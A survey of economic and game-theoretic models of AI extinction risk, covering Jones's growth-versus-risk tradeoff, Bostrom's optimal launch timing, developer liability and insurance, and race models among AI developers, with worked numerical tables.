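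Even a developer with no rivals would have to decide whether the gains were worth the danger, and in some models it could rationally accept a high risk of extinction. Competition, the usual explanation for why these companies go ahead, may therefore not be the only reason.

### Growth against extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper; later version published in *American Economic Review: Insights*) starts from the value of a year of life, which is about $250,000 for a typical American. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

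The acceptable risk then depends on relative risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people are. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

A one-step version shows how much this matters. Let today's consumption be 1, the utility of being dead 0 and the utility of life today 6. With logarithmic utility, consuming c is worth 6 + ln c. With γ = 2, it is worth 7 − 1/c. Suppose AI either raises everyone's consumption tenfold or, with probability δ, kills everyone. The gamble breaks even when

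(1 − δ) × u(10) = 6

With logarithmic utility, u(10) is 8.3 and the break-even risk is 28%. With γ = 2, u(10) is 6.9 and the break-even risk is 13%.

| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2, people already have six sevenths of the best life money could buy, so they should never accept a risk of more than one seventh to get the rest. Even the lowest figure in the table is about 25,000 times the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set for the Trinity test.

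Jones also modeled a society that can choose how long to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he admits is made up. Society should stop once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, society reaches that point after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With γ = 2, it reaches that point after four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

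In a more detailed model, all the risk comes at adoption, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% annual growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies only half as much risk as in the one-step version, because people would eventually have become rich anyway.

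Longer lives change the result far more than money does. The last column assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life don't have diminishing returns as extra dollars do. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. That justifies a risk of about 25% (1 − 1.5/2), even if consumption doesn't rise.

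Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would find extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out safety research, which might make it better to delay using the AI until the risk has fallen.

### The deaths that delay would allow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about extinction, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues for moving quickly to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

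In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit comes from a model that compares only launching now with never launching, so it is not a recommendation. The model also counts a year in the distant future the same as a year now. With a 3% annual discount rate, which Bostrom uses as a medium value, the limit falls to 44%.

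His next model allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how much safer the launch becomes in a year. The right side is roughly the chance of dying during that year when a launch would have saved you. The formula gives these results:

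| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

When safety work is slow, it is optimal in the model to launch with nearly a one in three chance of killing everyone, because too many people would die while waiting for the risk to fall.

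The model overstates the number of deaths during a short wait. It converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the launch risk in the 10% row falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate would rise as people now alive grew older, so the correct figure for a long wait is in between.

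In Bostrom's more detailed models, the better course is to move quickly until the AI system exists, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He expects safety work to advance fastest during that pause because researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programs or become permanent.

### Future generations, consent and learning

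In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though he says in a note introducing the online version that a full judgment would have to consider other factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this caveat is inadequate. Many people care about what happens after they die, so even a study of present people's preferences should not ignore future generations. Someone born in 2100 would lose little if superintelligence arrived nine years late, but would never exist if it killed everyone in 2030. Giving weight to such people makes waiting much more attractive.

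With γ = 2, Jones found that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a safer version could arrive a few decades later, most of those generations would live longer anyway.

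Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A majority could therefore vote to make a dying minority wait, though launching without consent would impose the risk on everyone who preferred a delay.

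The chance to learn more is a stronger reason for delay, because it applies even to people who would accept the gamble. Suppose the risk is either 2% or 40%, with equal probability, and research would reveal which. The average is 21%, so in the one-step version a society with logarithmic utility would launch immediately and expect a utility of 6.6. If it waited for the research and launched only if the risk was 2%, it would expect 7.1. With γ = 2, it should launch only if the research shows that the risk is 2%. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delay can be best when a technology's harms are hard to reverse, and extinction is the extreme case.

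However, Gan (2026) emphasizes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that how much a pause reduces risk depends on the research done during it. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, devoting all of a company's computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. A year at that pace would reduce it by 94%, compared with the 5% to 50% in the table above. Nobody knows how long a developer should wait, because the true rate has not been measured.

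Conclusions about pauses can also depend on small technical details. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In 2025 Houlden reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

### The company and its assets

Jones and Bostrom ask what would be good for everyone alive, or for the average person. A company deciding for itself would weigh a disaster differently, and how differently depends on whether its leaders would survive.

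If a company would be held liable for a disaster, harm beyond the value of its assets still does not deter it, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $20 billion from a new model that might help terrorists kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm is $10 trillion. A planner would release the model only if the chance of disaster was below about 0.2%, while a self-interested company would accept nearly 4%. Victims might not collect the full $500 billion, because much of the company's value is expected future profit, which the disaster would wipe out.

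A court can reduce the problem by applying negligence instead of strict liability. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes its liability. Suppose the $10 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and a precaution costing $4 billion would halve it. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only $2.5 billion in expected liability (0.5% of $500 billion), so the company doesn't take it. Under negligence, the precaution saves $5 billion (1% of $500 billion), so the company does.

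But under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care does not pay for the harm its models still cause, so it may release models that it should not. A court must also know what proper care is, and engineers have no settled standard for the most advanced AI.

### When the developers would die too

Liability cannot deter developers from risking extinction, because no court would exist afterward. But the developers would lose their own lives, a risk the owners of an insolvent thrift did not face. If the gains from AI were spread evenly, the developers' interests would be close to everyone else's, because each person alive would face the same gamble and the size of the population cancels out of Jones's equation.

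Developers' interests differ from other people's when developers get much more of the gain. At the American value of $10 million per life, a 1% risk of death costs one person $100,000. A company whose 5,000 employees counted only their own lives would therefore accept a 1% risk of extinction for $500 million. Across all eight billion people, the same risk costs about $800 trillion. The American value is too high for poorer countries, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between the two totals.

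Even completely selfish developers would value their own lives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, and that sharing safety techniques can therefore backfire. Suppose a developer would launch at any risk below 20%, while humanity as a whole should accept only risks below 5%. If the risk is 30%, the developer waits. If a shared safety technique then halves the risk to 15%, the developer launches, and the risk people face rises from zero to 15%.

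Money is a weak reason for a rich person to take such a risk. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from the gamble than rich ones. On the γ = 2 scale used above, someone who consumes half the average should accept a 26% risk of death to consume ten times as much, while someone who consumes 100 times the average should accept only about 0.1%. A billionaire who accepts more than that must be much less risk averse or want something other than consumption. Bostrom mentions glory and influence, and the hope of a much longer life, which comes from his own argument, is another possible motive.

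### Insurance and the law

The US Congress tried to address the judgment-proof problem in nuclear power decades before Shavell modeled it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant owners to carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If damages exceed that amount, every reactor owner must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This guarantees victims some compensation and gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other plants. But the Act also caps owners' liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses, so part of the judgment-proof problem remains.

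A similar law for AI would need insurers willing to sell the cover, and some are becoming less willing to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from certain policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can handle many unrelated claims, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about whether anyone would insure a developer against catastrophe.

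The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose a flaw in a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the flaw also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $20 billion after that accident would make the developer bear the full expected loss. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay the damages.

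Unlike ordinary liability, the proposal would cover even extinction risk. But it works only if a minor accident happens first, and a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A developer that hid its near misses would also escape the damages. Developers could reasonably object that a court might make them pay billions for a danger that did not exist.

The laws passed so far are much milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require insurance. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, though a separate directive makes producers liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can also sue AI companies under ordinary negligence law,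 but this does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

### What company heads say about the odds

Several heads of AI companies say the risk of disaster is substantial, whereas the people who ran AIG's swaps business and Boeing's 737 MAX program apparently thought it was remote. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said earlier that year that the chance of annihilation was about 20%. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Jones says in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that developers acknowledge a "double-edged sword".

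These figures are rough opinions about different outcomes, and Amodei's could include disasters that most people would survive. Stating a high probability also requires little of a company head, and may even help the company by making its product sound powerful. Still, the statements make it harder to argue that company heads are building AI only because they believe it is safe.

Some AI developers clearly take the medical argument seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading summarizes Bostrom's view and does not show that his argument changed any decision at Anthropic.

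If Amodei's 25% meant the chance of extinction, it would be too high for a society with γ = 2 that gained only wealth, but acceptable in Jones's model if AI also halved the death rate. Even then, it would not justify launching immediately. If safety work reduced the danger by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be almost three years, and considerably longer at the world's actual death rate. A company head who believed the 25% estimate and had no competitors would have good selfish reasons to wait.

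## When AI developers race each other

A developer with no competitors can wait while safety research makes its system less dangerous, but if it has competitors, waiting may only let one of them finish first. Several researchers have modeled this choice as a game that the developers play once. The researchers disagree about whether a larger possible catastrophe makes developers more careful, and about whether having fewer developers helps.

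### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome, because the race is over.

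A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since it matters who won only if the AI works. The cut also costs the team ε/n, because its own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

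se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
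| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, an effect Armstrong and colleagues called the curse of too much information. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skimping on safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, so a close race is very dangerous.

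There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. When teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot, adding teams can slightly lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners. Less enmity lowers the risk in every case, and halving it reduces the 60% risk in the table to 20%.

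### One table, two games

A simpler game illustrates the later dispute. Two developers each decide whether to race or pause. Each values winning at 10, losing at −10 and doom at −90. If at least one races, doom follows with probability q. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and if both pause, nothing happens.

A developer that races alone expects a payoff of 10(1 − q) − 90q. One that pauses while its rival races expects −10(1 − q) − 90q. If both race, the wins and losses average to zero and each expects −90q.

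| Chance of doom | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). Both therefore race, though both would prefer a joint pause.

At q = 20%, the game is a stag hunt. Racing alone now yields −10, so a developer should pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and race only if it expects the rival to race. The game changes at q = 10%, where racing alone yields 0.

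### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that an agreement not to build such an AI could not hold unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". He reasoned that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a country that has held back from building such an AI has no way to respond once its rival switches one on.

The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, replies that the 50% threshold is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. In general, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at

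q = W/(W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D the size of the loss from doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10%, as in the table. If it is 99 times as bad, the switch comes at 1%. By this reasoning, a larger catastrophe does make restraint possible.

The economist David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), which considers two rivals close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Deploying costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the two sides divide a prize of V, with a share S going to the side that did not deploy. If it is unsafe, each side loses D.

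- The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both lines contain (1 − π)D, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better once the prize exceeds

V_P = I/[(1 − 2S)π]

The size of the catastrophe appears nowhere in this threshold. It does appear in the prize at which deploying is worth more than nothing:

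V_S = [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Suppose deploying costs 8, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, the loser of the race gets nothing and a catastrophe causes each side a loss of 90. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival do so if the prize is above 10 (V_P), but it has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 32.5 (V_S). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, for example, the leader expects −10 and the follower expects −18, so each side rushes to deploy an AI that it expects to be bad for itself. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, V_P stays at 10 while V_S rises to 235, which widens the region.

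Tan's third proposition has a sign error. It states that V_P − V_S grows with the catastrophe, but V_S − V_P grows instead. The conclusion that the region widens is still correct.

The earlier table contains both results. Against a rival who races, a developer expects −18 from racing and −26 from pausing when q is 20%. Both figures include the same −18 for doom, so the difference of 8 comes entirely from the prize. If doom were worth −9,000, the figures would be −1,800 and −1,808, and racing would still be better by 8. Tan describes a player who is sure that the rival will race, while the post is about whether two players who both pause would have any reason to stop pausing.

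Most real developers are unsure what their rivals will do. At q = 20%, pausing is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If the payoff from doom is −990 instead of −90, that threshold falls to 4%. A larger catastrophe can therefore strongly affect an uncertain developer's choice, even when it wouldn't change the choice of a developer that is certain of its rival's plans. Tan models a race already under way and distinguishes this from a RAND model of the choice before a race begins.

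### When a second racer adds to the danger

Cancellation also depends on the assumption, about physics and engineering, that waiting "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe", as Tan writes. The table reflects the same assumption, since catastrophe is equally likely with one racer or two.

Suppose instead that a second racer raises q, the probability of catastrophe, from 20% to 30%, because each developer hurries more when it has a rival. Racing against a rival that is certain to race now gives −27, while pausing still gives −26, so pausing is better. The second racer gains 8 from its chance at the prize and loses 90 times the probability it adds, so it should drop out if it adds more than about 9 percentage points. The size of the catastrophe deters again because a player's own choice now changes the odds. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the second racer should drop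 out if it added more than about 0.9 points.

*Racing to the Precipice* supports this because teams in its model choose how safe to be. The model defines enmity as the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and doom, so the payoffs in the table imply an enmity of 0.2 (20 divided by 100). If doom is ten times worse, enmity falls to about 0.02. For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ at 0.2, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

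Tan's own model also gives a reason to doubt the assumption. The probability that the AI is safe rises with time spent on safety research, so a race that brings deployment forward makes a catastrophe more likely. Cancellation applies at the last moment, when the rival would deploy the same system at the same time anyway, but it is much less convincing as an account of the years before that.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If q = 20% and racing guarantees that the rival races too, pausing is better if it brings the rival's chance of racing below about 69%, since 0.69 × −26 is roughly −18.

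The post assumes that whichever AI arrives first determines the outcome. Its author suggested in the comments that if a losing developer's AI could also destroy everyone, pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident that stops short of catastrophe, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That follows if people learn from the accident only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had believed. But they may also learn that one is more likely than they had thought. In the table, raising q from 5% to 20% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Even in Tan's formula, lowering the chance of a safe AI from 80% to 40% doubles V_P from 10 to 20, because the winner is less likely to collect the prize.

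### Two competitors or ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the unusual conclusion that having two competitors is worse than having any other number. In the model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they kill everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest choice.

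A developer that is more careful than its rivals can loosen its restrictions to match theirs without adding danger. All developers therefore end up equally careful, at the level set by the one that most wants to win. Tan's cancellation applies here too, but only to developers that are catching up. A developer that loosens its restrictions further than anyone else adds to the risk, and it would die in the catastrophe like everyone else.

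Suppose a 10% stronger system improves a developer's odds of winning by about a third. With the payoffs in the earlier table, Polborn's formula then gives a chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of 14% with two developers, 10% with five and 6% with ten. The risk falls with more developers because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but is no less dangerous. If catastrophe were ten times worse, the chance of it with two developers would fall below 2%. But complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because no developer can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

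*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the chance of doom rises.

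The expected value of reaching AGI also turns negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but the firms race anyway. A firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe too, Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' school, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning applies to the 20% row of the earlier table, where a developer expects −10 even from winning unopposed, but −26 if its rival reaches AGI.

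Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, they may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. They make it more dangerous when many firms are racing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives numbers for a scenario in which labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable as AI surpasses human scientists.

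| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, the industry accepts a month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that threshold, and another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the prize.

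These figures describe a scenario and don't measure the real risk. The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule that is due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but if labs count the whole hazard first, the contest accounts for only 39%.

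The models disagree about whether fewer developers would be safer because they assume different sources of danger. If the danger comes only from the most reckless developer, as in Polborn's earlier paper, a tenth developer adds little risk. But a tenth developer also brings another system that could go wrong. Gan tested this case by giving each lab's system its own fixed hazard. Labs sometimes slowed down as their number grew, but total risk still rose with each added lab, from one to five. Since real systems can fail separately, the case for fewer developers seems somewhat stronger than the case for more.

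### The belief that one is safer

Some developers say they are racing because a rival would be less careful. Tan reads statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman this way, and calls this extra motive to race the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the developer's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of building a safe AI.

When the leading developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. In Tan's example, the prize had to exceed 10 for leading to be worthwhile. If the leader thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, that threshold falls to 4.4. If it puts the rival's at 70%, the threshold falls below zero, and the leader would deploy even if the prize were worthless. A warning shot that made catastrophe look worse would strengthen the leader's motive to deploy before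 its rival.

A careful developer can lower the risk of catastrophe by joining the race. If a rival building AI alone would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a developer with a 20% chance joins and is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 25%. But competition may make both hurry. If hurrying adds more than 5 percentage points to each developer's risk, the careful developer has made the world more dangerous by joining.

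The developer may still want to join. Suppose competition adds 10 points, so that its own risk is 30% and the rival's is 40%. The average risk rises from 30% to 35%. Using the payoffs from the table, the developer expects −20 if it wins and −42 if it loses, an average of −31, compared with −34 if it stays out. A developer that sincerely wants to prevent a disaster, and is right that it is safer than its rival, can therefore still make a disaster more likely by joining.

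A developer's belief that it is safer than its rival will often be wrong. If two rivals each believe this, at least one of them must be mistaken. Staff also see their own company's precautions in detail but their rival's mostly from outside, so they can easily misjudge which company is safer.

### The unilateralist's curse

The saviour premium is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, a term Bostrom and two colleagues introduced in 2016, although Tan equates the two. The curse can arise among developers who trust each other, want the same thing and have no interest in winning.

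Suppose five developers could each launch a powerful AI, and launching it would be a mistake. Each studies the question carefully and independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the AI is safe. If any developer can launch on its own judgment, the outcome depends on whichever one is most optimistic about safety. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%.

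Developers could protect themselves by launching only if a majority agreed. With five developers, that would lower the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% to under 1%, provided their errors were independent. Their errors would probably be correlated, since the companies use similar methods and read the same research. A majority could also block a safe launch.

A developer affected by the curse launches only because its estimate is wrong, so correct information would stop it. But a player in the prisoner's dilemma already knows the odds and races anyway.

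### Making the developer pay

Tan proposes charging a developer that deploys an unsafe AI. The follower would not owe this money, so the charge would not cancel out. He calculates that in a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2D would make the leader wait as long as a planner who counted both players' losses. In his example, 2D is 180, and a liability of that size raises the prize needed for deployment from 10 to 55.

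No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody could collect. This is an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. Tan therefore proposes that developers post collateral in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. He accepts that developers could not post twice the cost of a catastrophe but argues that smaller amounts would still help.

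Under his formula, however, the developer loses its collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If the loss were certain, the collateral could be much smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 36 would deter as well as a 20% chance of losing 180. The scheme would then depend on whether the certifier could recognize an unsafe AI. The rule of 2D also includes only the two players' losses, so it sets the collateral too low if anyone else is in danger.

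*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a further weakness: AI company leaders appear to believe that winning the race means deciding humanity's future. In the table, when q = 20%, a charge of more than 8 for racing would make a developer pause even if its rival races. If its leaders valued winning at 1,000 and losing at −1,000, the charge would have to exceed 800.

### Sharing the prize

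A "windfall clause" is a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies one in a race much like that of Armstrong and colleagues, where sharing matters because it makes losing less painful. Tan calculates the share for the loser that would delay deployment as long as the planner would:

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

In his example this comes to 41%. With an equal split, nobody would gain by deploying first, however large the prize. Tan considers too much delay a safe error because the benefits would still be available later, but Bostrom would object that many people would die waiting for them.

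Sharing money would not be enough if the developers mainly want power or glory. A promise to share is also hard to enforce, because the winner might be strong enough to ignore it. A developer that agreed to share when it thought it could lose may no longer want to after it has won.

Publishing every discovery immediately would also remove the prize. In Gan's model, labs that did this would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. This is consistent with the curse of too much information, which concerns knowing how far ahead a rival is rather than having access to its discoveries. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs did publish.

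### Fewer firms and binding promises

Merging developers would reduce the risk in most of these models, and merging them all into one would end the race. But in Polborn's earlier model, reducing five competitors to two raises the risk from 10% to 14%. A merger would also concentrate power, and a government can merge only the companies under its control. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest a public AI project that puts safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious. But such a project would make no difference if the danger depended only on the most reckless developer.

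A firm might also commit to going slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. But Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep without winning. With two labs any prize is large enough, but with three it must be worth more than three times as much, and with five more than 15 times. Otherwise the rivals speed up. Even when they slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

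The rule has to cover the labs' speed as well as the share of computing power they devote to safety. When Gan raised that share from 5% to 25% for every lab, the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs used the extra safety to race faster.

Any such promise is worth little unless rivals can check it. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, but the winner of this race may never need its rivals' cooperation again. Tan thinks monitoring would calm developers while they were all far from finishing, but that near the end, a developer that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize, so that the developer in second place would have something to lose by rushing.

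## AI companies trying to slow down in 2026

In the race models described so far, each developer chooses once how much risk to take. Real developers can change speed at any time and respond to their rivals. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the leading AI companies, both said that the industry should slow down and delayed some of their own work. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

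### Two firms and a moving safety level

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is ahead of safety, and the hazard rate may grow as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the AI systems that firms have already built stay dangerous until safety catches up.

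A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Since the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give racing from the safety level the same value. They then ask which of two patterns is an equilibrium. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms that are level with each other keep the frontier at the safety level.

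| Effective hazard | Stable pattern | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In the example, profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to their growth, which is worth the danger if the hazard is below 0.5. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing down from 1 to g lowers the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, or 1. A joint slowdown lowers each firm's growth by only half as much, because each firm also loses less to its rival.

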